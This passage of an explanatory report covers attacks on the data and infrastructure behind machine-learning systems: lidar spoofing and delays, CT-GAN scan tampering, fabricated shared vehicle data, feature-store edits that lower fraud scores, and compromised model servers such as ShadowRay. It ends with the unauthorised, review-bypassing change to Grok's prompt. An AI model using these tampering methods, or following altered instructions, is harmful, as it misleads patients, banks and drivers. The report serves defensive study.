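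Practical fusion software is more complicated and may reject a disagreement this large or treat the measurements as two separate objects. But a neural network that has learned to rely on lidar can have the same weakness. The ATLAS lidar benchmark, which a different group of Zhang and colleagues developed, includes one detector, LoGoNet, that combines camera and lidar data. The simulated attacks changed only the lidar data. When they deleted all the points in a 20-degree sector, LoGoNet missed nearly every target vehicle. In the hardest injection test, it reported the ghost in 37% of cases, slightly more often than CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone.

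The benchmark may understate how useful the camera is. It counts a vehicle as detected only if the volume shared by the predicted and real boxes is at least 70% of the total volume they cover. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so LoGoNet may sometimes have reported a vehicle in roughly the right place, where a planner could have braked for it, and still failed the test.

Attackers can also design an attack to survive fusion. Zhang and colleagues describe researchers who falsified only lidar data but placed the false points so that the lidar would dominate the fused result. Other researchers shaped a physical object so that neither the camera nor the lidar detected it.

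The rule for combining sensors determines which attacks become harder. If a vehicle brakes whenever either of two sensors detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false obstacle. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking reverses this. A slow yard truck can stop for a false obstacle without much danger, so its designers could sensibly choose to brake when either sensor detects something. On a motorway, false braking is also dangerous, so the choice is more difficult.

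Vehicles can also treat implausible data as a warning. Software can check whether an object moves in a physically possible way, blocks the lidar's view of things behind it, and fits its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues find that such checks work best outdoors, where there is more to compare. Monitoring the planner's decisions covers more types of attack but mainly catches large or persistent errors. Vehicles could also compare their detections with those of nearby vehicles, if the connection is good and the other vehicles are trustworthy.

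### Adding more lidars

Extra sensors of the same type can help against an attack on one of them. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues put one, two or three lidars on a simulated vehicle in a digital model of Tokyo's Shinjuku district and attacked only the central one. One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points by 1 to 3 metres, and the other deleted every point in a sector of up to 40 degrees. The driving software, Autoware, merges the points from all lidars before detecting objects, so the other lidars filled in much of what was missing.

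Lee and colleagues measured the share of normally detected vehicles that the detector missed under attack. Against full-strength attacks, adding a second lidar reduced this share by about 75% when the attack moved points and 65% when it deleted a sector. Using three lidars reduced it by about 83% for both attacks.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because the reported reductions of 75% and 83% are hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. When the attack moved points, the detector found more than 99% of all vehicles with two or three lidars, compared with about 30% with one, which suggests a reduction well above 90%. By either set of figures, the benefit for vehicles is large. The pedestrian results are much weaker evidence, because with one lidar the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack.

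The simulation also favoured the defence. The lidars' fields of view overlapped almost completely, whereas a real vehicle may have areas that only one lidar covers. In the two-lidar version, the sensors were only about 7 centimetres apart. A real laser beam can be wider than the lidar it targets, so one beam might hit both sensors. Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker would need a separate spoofer for every lidar with a view of the object, but a flood of pulses that needs no synchronisation might affect neighbouring lidars together. They applied the attacks in software and measured detections, so the study doesn't show whether the vehicle would have braked.

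Merging the point clouds from two lidars offers little protection against ghost objects, because the second lidar adds real points without removing the false ones. To use the second lidar against injection, software would have to compare the two clouds before merging them.

### Delayed data

An attacker can also mislead a vehicle with genuine data that is out of date. The resulting error depends on how fast the object and the vehicle are moving relative to each other:

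position error = relative speed × delay.

When a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), data that is one second old misplaces a stationary object by 15 metres relative to the vehicle, so an obstacle that appears 25 metres ahead is really 10 metres away. For a yard truck moving at 5 km/h, the error would be only 1.4 metres. A car travelling at the same speed as the vehicle behind it would appear in almost the right place, because the gap between them has not changed.

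These errors occur only if the software treats the old data as current. Given a lidar scan's true age, it could correct for the vehicle's own movement and put the stationary obstacle in the right place. A hidden delay is therefore more dangerous than one visible in the timestamps.

When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by a second in their nuScenes test, BEVFusion put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They note that published attacks have sometimes delayed detection by more than 8 seconds. Delaying sensor data takes much less precision than spoofing it because the attacker doesn't have to falsify a particular object.

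Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied much shorter delays. Cameras and lidars take measurements at different times, so fusion software uses timestamps to match each image with the lidar scan closest in time. By interfering with the timing, an attacker inside the vehicle's network can make the software match an image with an older scan. The images and scans are genuine, so software that looks for suspicious content may find nothing wrong.

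The table shows how lidar data arriving one frame late affected detection. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100, which rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones.

| Detector and dataset | Object | No delay | Lidar one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | Cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, KITTI | Pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, KITTI | Cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
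| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

Part of the fall probably comes from misplaced boxes rather than missing cars. KITTI's lidar produces about 10 frames a second, so at 15 metres per second a one-frame delay shifts a stationary car by 1.5 metres. If the car is 4.5 metres long and the shift is along its length, the overlap between the real and predicted boxes is

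(4.5 − 1.5) / (4.5 + 1.5) = 0.5.

A test that requires an overlap of 0.7 would count this car as missed, although the planner would still have a detection of a car ahead. The score therefore exaggerates the danger from a short delay, at least when the car is far away.

Delaying the camera data barely affected MVXNet and slightly reduced BEVFusion's scores, so both detectors rely mainly on lidar. But in a program that combines detection and tracking, a three-frame camera delay cut tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. Protecting only the lidar's timing would leave such a program vulnerable to camera delays.

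Shahriar and colleagues also carried out the attack on a small automotive network that replayed recorded sensor data. By interfering with the network's shared clock, they made the fusion software combine camera and lidar frames from different moments. They also tested the attack on Autoware in a driving simulator, and report collisions and braking for no reason. The simulation included the false data's effect on the vehicle's behaviour, but it assumed an attacker already inside the network.

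### Tests on complete driving systems

False lidar data can survive a complete driving system. Sato and colleagues, Yahia and colleagues, and Hallyburton and Pajic all used such data to make real vehicles crash or brake unnecessarily. These were staged demonstrations on research or military-style vehicles, and they don't show how often the attacks would succeed in traffic.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial vehicles, stickers that had fooled sign detectors in research rarely worked. This is good evidence that an attack can work well on a model and fail on a vehicle. It is weaker evidence about lasers and false positions, since a sticker's effect usually depends on the model.

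Zhang and colleagues exclude systems in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Their graph assumes separate programs for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, so their conclusions may not apply to such a network. The network may lack a separate tracker, which can ignore brief errors but which an attacker could also confuse by changing labels. It might learn from past frames to disregard a sudden gap in the data, or it might react to a single false frame. If it uses only cameras, it has no second type of sensor to correct a blinded camera.

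A test of such a system would have to measure how its steering and braking change when someone falsifies the sensor signal. Counting missed detections would not be enough, because the system may never produce a list of detected objects.

### How far the sceptics are right

Sceptics are right that a success rate against a detector is not a crash rate. For an attack to cause a crash, it has to pass every stage:

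chance of a crash = chance of deceiving the sensor × chance of surviving fusion × chance of lasting long enough × chance of a dangerous scene.

Each probability is conditional on the attack having succeeded at the earlier stages. If the four values were, for illustration, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, an attack that deceives the sensor 90% of the time would cause a crash in 4.5% of attempts.

But an attacker can choose the conditions. He can wait by a crossing until somebody steps out, which makes a dangerous scene almost certain. The chance of surviving fusion may also be an average across vehicles, with the false data nearly always surviving in some and almost never in others. If he also finds a vehicle model in which lidar dominates the fusion, both probabilities rise to nearly 1, and the chance of a crash becomes 45%. Every vehicle with the same sensors and software would probably have the same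 weakness.

The evidence therefore supports sceptics who doubt that laboratory success rates measure danger on the road. It doesn't show that vehicles in general are safe, because researchers have tested so few of the attacks against fusion. A warehouse operator can learn more from a few end-to-end tests on its own model of truck than from an average across many vehicles. Those tests should include sustained attacks and hidden delays, because tracking and fusion handle brief or obvious errors best.

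## Tampering with data in transit, in pipelines and in feature stores

An attacker who can reach sensor data, such as a lidar scan, after it has been recorded can alter it as well as delay it. This doesn't require a laser or a radio transmitter, only access to a cable, database or software that handles the data. Hospitals and banks pass data through many of these before a model uses it, and connected vehicles may soon do the same.

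### Altered scans on a hospital network

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed how an attacker could add signs of lung cancer to a CT scan, or remove them, before anyone examines the scan. A CT scanner sends its images in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to a central archive. Radiologists and screening software then fetch the images from the archive, so an attacker between the scanner and the archive can mislead both the radiologists and the software.

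The researchers tested this access at a hospital, with its permission. They entered at night, after cleaners had opened the doors, and connected a small computer between the scanner and the network in 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy. The scanner's workstation sent the images twice, and the researchers could read both copies, although one of the transfers was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

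The attack software cuts a small cube of tissue out of a scan, blanks the middle and has a neural network fill the gap to match the surroundings. A network trained on large nodules adds a tumour, while one trained on tiny benign nodules leaves tissue that looks healthy. Pasting in a tumour from another patient was much less convincing. A radiologist identified all ten scans with pasted-in tumours, though he also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

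Three radiologists and a prize-winning screening model then examined 80 scans from a public collection, including 30 with injected cancer and 30 with cancer removed. Mirsky and colleagues write that the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the injected cases and judged 94% of the removal cases healthy, and that the model misdiagnosed every altered scan. Their detailed results are slightly weaker. Counted by patient, the radiologists missed the removed cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%), and the model missed it in 26 of 30 scans, though it reported cancer in all 30 injected cases.

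When the researchers warned the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, the injections still misled them 60% of the time and the removals 87%. These figures are rough because this trial included only five scans of each kind.

The attack would almost certainly still work if the model were changed, since the same images deceived a neural network and three people. However, the hospital test used a dummy and the diagnosis trial used public scans, so nobody has shown an altered scan of a real patient passing through a hospital to a diagnosis. A follow-up scan might expose an injected tumour, unless the attacker altered that one too.

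### Whether medical images are better protected now

Encryption would have kept the researchers from reading the scans, and a digital signature added by the scanner would have revealed any change. DICOM supports both, but *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard doesn't require manufacturers to build these features in or hospitals to use them. In October 2025, the study found 9,141 DICOM services that anyone could reach over the internet, of which 410 supported encryption.

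*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) more carefully excluded decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers, and found 3,979 vulnerable services. All lacked encryption and accepted connections without authentication, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. DICOM includes a command for storing files, so an attacker could add falsified images to a server that doesn't check who is sending them. The researchers did not try this, for ethical reasons.

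Patient records may be easier to alter than images. Hospitals exchange diagnoses and medication doses in HL7, a text format used mainly to send and update records. Brüggemann and colleagues found 917 HL7 services on the internet, and only 14 showed any sign of checking the sender. They assume that an outsider could change data on almost all of them, but did not test this because doing so could have corrupted patients' records.

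Both surveys covered systems exposed to the internet, so they don't show how many hospitals now encrypt the internal traffic that Mirsky and colleagues intercepted. In the United States, a planned update to the HIPAA Security Rule, which governs electronic health data, would expand the encryption requirements, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the government has moved the target date for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027. The existing rule still applies.

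There is little sign that criminals want to alter scans. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* reported no known attacks like CT-GAN as of 2023. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy server for nine months and logged 3,425 DICOM requests, of which 87% only checked whether the server was working and 12% searched for records. Yaben and colleagues also found that most visitors to their decoy went no further than a connection check, but they suspect that more skilled visitors recognised the decoy and left.

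### False data shared between vehicles

In collaborative perception, vehicles send each other sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry. This also gives an attacker who controls one car a way to mislead the others.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies such an attacker. Encrypting and signing messages does not stop him, because his car is a legitimate participant and he falsifies the data before the car signs it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in its 300 simulated scenarios.

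| What the vehicles share | Adding a false vehicle | Hiding a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate output of a neural network | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished list of detected objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The test for a false vehicle was lenient, because any overlap between the detected object and the intended position counted as a success. The last row shows that an attacker's options depend on what the cars share. If they share finished lists of detected objects, an attacker can easily add an entry but can't delete a vehicle that an honest car has also reported.

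The attack on raw points needs no access to the detection model, so it could work on different models. To falsify a network's intermediate output, the attacker uses the parameters of the shared model, which he has because his own car carries a copy. Replacing the shared model would not stop him for long, because his car would receive the new one too.

The researchers also recorded data from three real cars at a test facility and replayed it through Apollo. In one scenario, a ghost vehicle appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle for 45 frames and failed in the last five, but by then Apollo could no longer avoid a collision.

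As a defence, Zhang and colleagues had each car share a map of the areas it saw as empty or occupied. If one car reports a vehicle where another sees empty road, the software raises an alarm. They report that this caught 91.5% of attacks, with false alarms in 3% of cases. A breakdown by type of attack gives lower detection rates of 81% to 84%, possibly at a different alarm threshold. The check fails if no honest car can see the area, which is when collaborative perception is most useful.

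A later attack, described in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), avoids such obvious contradictions by shifting the apparent position of a real car by no more than half a metre per frame. The real and false positions overlap so much that earlier defences, including the shared maps, caught fewer than 13% of the attacks. But tracking and prediction software can turn a small, steady shift into a forecast that the car will change lanes. In a driving simulator, shifting a car towards the victim's lane caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios. Shifting an approaching car away raised the risk of a collision in 40%. A new defence that examines only the objects most relevant to the victim's driving caught 58% to 84% of attacks, with false alarms in 5% of cases.

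### How a feature store supplies a live decision

A bank's fraud model must assess a card payment within milliseconds, which is too little time to search the customer's full history, so it relies on precomputed values from a feature store.

Most feature stores keep two copies of their data. According to KubeDojo's *Module 5.2*, the offline copy holds the full history for training and answers queries in seconds or minutes, while the online copy holds only the latest values and answers in milliseconds. DataTalks.Club's *Feature Stores* describes fraud-detection systems in which daily jobs calculate the values and a live service uses them to score each purchase and block suspicious ones.

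The security of the online copy depends mostly on who can write to it and how fresh its values are. The model only needs to read the values, but the jobs that calculate them need permission to change them, so an attacker who takes over such a job gains that permission. Each value is correct only for the moment it was calculated, and a daily job would be far too slow for a count of transactions in the past hour.

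An attacker who changes a value in the online copy affects the next decision about that customer. The effect is limited to the records he edits and ends when a job overwrites them. If he poisons the offline copy instead, nothing happens until the bank retrains its model, but the new model may make wrong decisions about many customers.

### Changing a fraud score without touching the model

Suppose a simple fraud model uses one input, the number of transactions on a card in the last hour. It calculates

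z = −4 + 0.15 × transactions in the last hour

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The model learned the numbers −4 and 0.15 from past fraud. A thief who has used a stolen card 40 times in an hour gets a z of 2 and a score of 0.88, so a bank that blocks payments scoring above 0.5 would stop him. If an accomplice changes the 40 to 0 in the online feature store, z falls to −4 and the score to 0.02. The bank then approves the payment, even though the model calculated the score correctly from the number it received.

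The accomplice could make a smaller change. The score reaches 0.5 at about 27 transactions, so lowering the count from 40 to 26 is enough, and a card with 26 transactions looks less suspicious than one with none.

Poisoning would have to change the model itself. If false training data lowered the weight from 0.15 to 0.05, 40 transactions would score 0.12 for every customer, not only the thief.

An attacker can also lower the score without entering a false count. The table shows several ways to do this for the same 40 transactions.

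| What the attacker changes | Number the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0.88 |
| The count, to just under the limit | 26 | 0.48 |
| The unit, from transactions per hour to per minute | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| The update job, so that the store keeps an old value | 1 | 0.02 |
| The customer's identity, to that of someone less active | 2 | 0.02 |
| The preprocessing, so that it caps counts at 10 | 10 | 0.08 |

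A changed unit affects every customer, so the bank would probably notice that its model had stopped blocking anyone. A similar change to a single file is harder to spot. A DICOM file records the distance between pixels, which software needs to measure a tumour. A nodule 14 pixels across measures 9.8 mm if the pixels are 0.7 mm apart, but 7 mm if someone changes the spacing to 0.5 mm. Mirsky and colleagues note that most lung nodules under 8 mm are benign, so this edit could make a dangerous nodule look harmless without altering the image.

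To exploit a stale value, the attacker only has to stop the update job before the thief starts spending. The store then keeps a number that was correct when the job wrote it. Rejecting old values helps only if the bank also handles missing values safely. If its software replaces a missing value with zero, an attacker can lower the score to 0.02 by causing an outage.

Swapping identities gives the thief another customer's count and may give that customer the thief's, which could get the innocent customer's card blocked. The numbers in the store are all still genuine, but some are attached to the wrong person.

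An attacker who can edit the preprocessing code can change the results for chosen inputs only. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes how someone with access to the live scoring code could make it recognise an unusual combination of inputs and return whatever result he wants. A thief could use an odd purchase amount as the signal, and the code would work normally for everyone else.

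### Why accuracy tests and drift monitors may miss it

Developers usually test a model's accuracy on a stored set of examples with known answers. An attacker who changes only the live values leaves those examples intact, so the model scores as well as it did before the attack.

A bank can also measure accuracy on live payments, but it often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, perhaps weeks later. Even then, a few errors barely change the accuracy figure. If the bank scores a million payments a day and an attacker gets 20 fraudulent ones through, accuracy falls by 0.002 percentage points.

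Drift monitors compare recent inputs or scores with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the overall pattern changes. Suppose the average count is about 1, with a standard deviation of 3. Changing 20 counts from 40 to 0 moves the average by

20 × 40 / 1,000,000 = 0.0008.

Random variation alone moves the average of a million payments by about 3 / √1,000,000, or 0.003, so the attack's effect on the average can't be distinguished from chance. Swapping two customers' counts doesn't change the average.

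AWS recommends alerts for unexpected patterns in a model's classifications and suggests they can reveal subtle poisoning. Such alerts would work well against a changed unit or a cap that affected thousands of customers. They are much less likely to catch changes to a few records, unless the bank monitors small groups, such as new accounts that make large payments.

An investigator who finds a wrong value may blame an ordinary bug rather than an attacker, especially if they see such bugs often. HelpMeTest's *Feature Store Testing and Data Lineage Validation* lists stale data and mismatches between the online and offline copies among the common bugs in feature stores.

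### Flaws in pipeline software

Recent flaws in Feast, an open-source feature store, show how an attacker could get the access they need. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11157* (2026) describes one in version 0.53.0 that could let someone who can already edit certain configuration files run commands on the machine that loads values into the store. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-11157* recommends that companies restrict who can change those files.

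Two later flaws are more serious because an outsider could exploit them without logging in. Averlon's *CVE-2026-56121* rates a flaw in the server that holds Feast's feature definitions 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It affects versions before 0.63.0. Averlon's *CVE-2026-18948* rates another flaw 9.9. In Feast's default configuration, this one allows an attacker to run code on the server that supplies features. Such an attacker could presumably change any value on its way to a model, but the published descriptions mention only stolen data and movement to other systems, not false predictions.

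Other pipeline tools have had similar problems. Many companies use Apache Airflow to schedule the jobs that prepare their data, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists two flaws in older versions as exploited by attackers. A critical flaw in MLflow, which tracks experiments and stores models, allowed outsiders to read files on its server in 2023. A break-in to pipeline software does not by itself show that anyone changed a model's inputs.

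### False traffic jams and a false news report

Most publicly known cases of false data feeds come from outside banking. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones along a street in Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on the nearly empty road. The phones reported their positions and speeds correctly, but Google's software treated them as 99 slow vehicles.

The stunt is good evidence that false traffic data can mislead a navigation app, but weak evidence about learned components, because ordinary code could colour a street red by averaging the speeds of the phones on it. Google does use machine learning to predict traffic and journey times, so if the app also used the false speeds to predict journey times, the error would have reached a trained model.

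In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, once the report was known to be false. Many commentators blamed trading programs that read the news automatically. Some of these programs may have used trained models, but a simple rule that sold shares on seeing "explosion" and "White House" would have done the same, and so would a frightened human trader. The case shows how quickly a false report from a trusted source can affect automated decisions.

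### What the lack of known feature-store attacks can show

There is no well-known public case of someone changing live values in a feature store to mislead a model. That would be unsurprising even if such attacks happened occasionally, because a case becomes public only if the victim notices the attack, recognises it and reports it. Suppose, for illustration, that victims detect 20% of attacks and publish 10% of those they detect. Each attack then has a 2% chance of becoming public, and

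chance of no public case = 0.98ⁿ

for n attacks. With 20 attacks, the chance of hearing nothing is 67%. With 200 it is about 2%. The silence is therefore reasonable evidence against a large wave of attacks but says little about a few.

Sceptics can also explain it by noting that a thief can avoid a high count much more easily by spreading his purchases over several cards than by breaking into a bank's database. Feature-store tampering makes most sense for an insider who already has write access.

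### Signatures, lineage and recomputation

Some hospitals and research archives protect their files with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends calculating one when a scan arrives at the archive and checking it regularly. The checks catch later damage but would not have caught the attack Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated, because the archive would have calculated the hash from the altered scan. An intruder who can write to the archive's database might replace the file and its hash.

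A digital signature solves the second problem, because an attacker can't produce a valid one without the signer's secret key. To solve the first, the scanner itself has to sign the image. Mirsky and colleagues consider this the best way to detect tampering, but had never seen a hospital archive use it. The radiologist's software and any screening model must also check the signature. For a fraud count, the signature should cover the customer's identity, the unit and the time as well as the number. Otherwise an attacker could reuse a genuine signed value for another customer or on another day.

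As *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes, signed content is only as trustworthy as its signer, and a phone could sign video from a virtual camera. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) proposes a registry that records whether a medical image's origin is known. An X-ray that passes two automated pixel checks would still count as unverified until the registry confirmed its origin.

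Watermarks hide a signal in the image itself, and tampering disturbs the signal. *VeriOrigin* (2026) uses a watermark to locate the changed part of an image and recover the original. The paper reports that the method is still fragile on one of its test sets, labelled MR. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks, and the reason may be that the added noise could interfere with a diagnosis.

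Lineage records show which source data and which version of the code produced each value. The product page *Feature Store* lists full lineage and access controls for individual features. With good records, a bank that discovers an altered job can find every payment the job affected. AWS recommends keeping older versions of features so that a company can restore clean ones. Both measures help mainly after someone has noticed a problem, and lineage records are reliable only if the accounts that write the features can't edit the records.

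Controls on write access are probably the cheapest protection. Only the job that calculates a feature should be able to change its values, and a second person should approve changes to that job's code. These controls would stop a curious analyst or someone with a stolen read-only password. They would not stop an intruder who takes over the job itself, because the false values would come from an authorised account.

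Recomputation can catch him. A separate program counts the card's transactions again from the original payment records and compares the result with the value the model received. It detects false counts, stale values, swapped identities and altered preprocessing without having to know how the attacker got in. Checking a random sample is not enough against a few changed records, however. If the bank rechecks 1% of payments and an attacker alters 20, the chance of catching at least one is

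1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

It is better to recheck every large payment before the money leaves the bank. This may take a few seconds longer, but it covers the cases in which an attacker has most to gain. The program that does the recheck needs its own code and its own access to the payment records. If it reads the same altered table as the first program, the two counts will agree and the attacker's payment will go through.

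## Compromise of the servers that run models

If an intruder controls the server that passes on the score from a bank's fraud model, the bank can approve a thief's payment even though the model received the correct transaction count and calculated the correct score. Since 2023, criminals have broken into many AI servers through the open-source framework Ray, mostly to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords, data and code. In the clearest known case of altered answers, where no break-in was reported, someone got round the review process at Elon Musk's company xAI in May 2025 and rewrote the instructions of its chatbot, Grok.

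### From a request to an answer

A model's weights are a file of numbers that other software must load and run. This software, called serving infrastructure, receives each request, chooses a model, prepares the input, runs the model, then checks and returns the result. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, for example, can run models built with many frameworks. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that Triton sends each request to a component called a backend, which runs models from one framework.

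An intruder who controls any of these stages can change the result.

| Stage | Normal job | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sends the request to the right model | Send it to an older, weaker model |
| Preprocessing | Turns the request into model input | Change a unit, crop an image or drop a field |
| Instructions | Adds a system prompt to a language model's input | Tell the model to favour one supplier |
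| Model execution | Loads the weights and calculates an output | Skip the calculation and return a stored answer |
| Filtering | Removes unsafe or low-confidence outputs | Switch the filter off, or make it hide real detections |
| Output | Returns the result to the application | Replace a fraud score of 0.88 with 0.02 |

An engineer who compared the weights with a trusted copy after any of these changes would find no difference. Most of the changes would also still work if the model were replaced. Changing the output takes the least knowledge, because the intruder only has to know that a high score means fraud. The intruder could also limit the change to one customer's requests.

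GPUHammer, which researchers demonstrated in 2025, changes a model's weights and so falls outside this class. It is a form of Rowhammer for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. A program on the same GPU as the model disturbs the memory until stored bits flip. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such weight can ruin a network's output, even though the file on disk is unchanged.

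### Ray and the trusted network

Ray spreads programs over a group of machines called a cluster, and companies use it to train, tune and serve models. Anyone who can reach a cluster's dashboard over the network can submit a job for Ray to run. Until November 2025, Ray could not check who submitted a job. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, acknowledged this when it announced a login feature (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*).

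Security researchers reported the missing check in 2023, along with four other flaws. It is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale fixed the other four but did not accept that this one was a vulnerability. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run whatever code people send it, so security has to be enforced outside the cluster, by operators who keep untrusted machines away. Anyscale had also hesitated to add authentication because users might rely on it and neglect the surrounding network, but it promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

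The argument is consistent, but many operators did not keep Ray inside a trusted network. Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, found that Ray's own guide for one common type of installation encouraged users to make the dashboard available on every network interface. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, labels the flaw "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position in its entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*. Many scanning tools skip disputed flaws, so a security team could scan an exposed cluster and get no warning.

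### What intruders did with Ray clusters

Oligo Security disclosed the first known campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. It hit education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations, among others. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. They installed cryptocurrency miners, stole password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and opened connections that let them control the machines remotely. Oligo's researchers also found exposed credentials for databases, cloud services and payment accounts on the servers, but this is weaker evidence of theft than the commands that copied the password hashes.

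Lumelsky and Elbaz reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* (November 2025) that new attackers were using the same flaw. The attackers' malware used each captured cluster to find and infect others. It limited itself to about 60% of a cluster's processing power, disguised its programs as system services and hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard. The attackers also stole database credentials and competed with other cryptocurrency miners for the machines, often shutting down the owners' workloads in the process. One captured cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

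Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were "exposed to the internet". They later give the number as "over 200,000" and say that "a portion" of these, whose size they do not give, was confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. They add that some were decoys. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes the 230,000 as servers "scanned" in the campaign, which Lumelsky and Elbaz did not write.

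The number of exposed servers is uncertain. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts in March 2024, the same month Oligo Security reported thousands of compromised servers. These numbers may be compatible, because one dashboard can control many machines and Oligo also reported hundreds of compromised clusters. The reported growth is harder to explain, because Lumelsky and Elbaz say the number of exposed servers rose from a few thousand to over 200,000, but a chart caption calls this a tenfold increase. A tenfold increase would mean the number started at about 20,000.

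### A second Ray flaw, exploited in 2026

On 17 August 2026 the US agency CISA added another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to deal with the flaw. Anyscale accepts that the listing is accurate (Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). The flaw affects versions before 2.52.0, which Anyscale released in November 2025.

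A flaw in Ray let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's computer if the developer was running Ray there and opened the page in Firefox or Safari. This weakens the argument that a trusted network is enough protection, because the developer's browser is already inside that network. OSV's advisory *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) attributes the flaw to the Ray developers' longstanding decision not to require authentication and rates its severity 9.4 out of 10.

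CISA does not publish details of how attackers use the flaws on its list. The Next Web reports that CISA describes this flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as "unknown". The listing is therefore good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but it does not show what they wanted. A developer's laptop rarely serves live predictions, although it may hold the passwords to machines that do.

Earlier that month, CISA had listed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications around language models. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), the flaw lets outsiders run code without logging in. Langflow applications contain the prompts and processing steps around a model, so an intruder might be able to change those too. CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaw, but not that they had changed anyone's prompts.

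### Triton and the gap between possible and observed manipulation

In May 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz told NVIDIA about three flaws in Triton that an outsider could combine to take over a server without logging in. Kovacs reports in *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* that NVIDIA published a fix on 4 August, in an update that covered more than a dozen flaws. According to Wiz, an attacker could manipulate responses, steal models, intercept data and attack the rest of the network.

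That account of what control of the server would allow is reasonable, but Wiz does not report an attack in which it happened. NVIDIA likewise lists data tampering and denial of service as possible effects in the flaw's official record (CVE Program, 2025). CISA's assessment in the same record, dated two days after the fix, lists exploitation as "none". Attackers may have tried to exploit the flaw on unpatched servers since then.

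In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found a compromised Ray server while it was answering a user's query. They pointed out that the attacker could have changed customers' requests or the model's responses, but did not report any sign that this had happened.

### Changed instructions at xAI and McKinsey

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, instructing it to "provide a specific response on a political topic" (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI also admitted that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering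 for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

Many users posted the answers and CNBC reproduced them, so they are not in doubt. The explanation comes only from xAI, but it is plausible, because xAI says it solved the problem by reversing the change, whereas fixing a fault in the weights would probably have meant retraining the model or going back to an older one. If xAI is right, this is a case of altered context, in which the model correctly followed instructions that were wrong.

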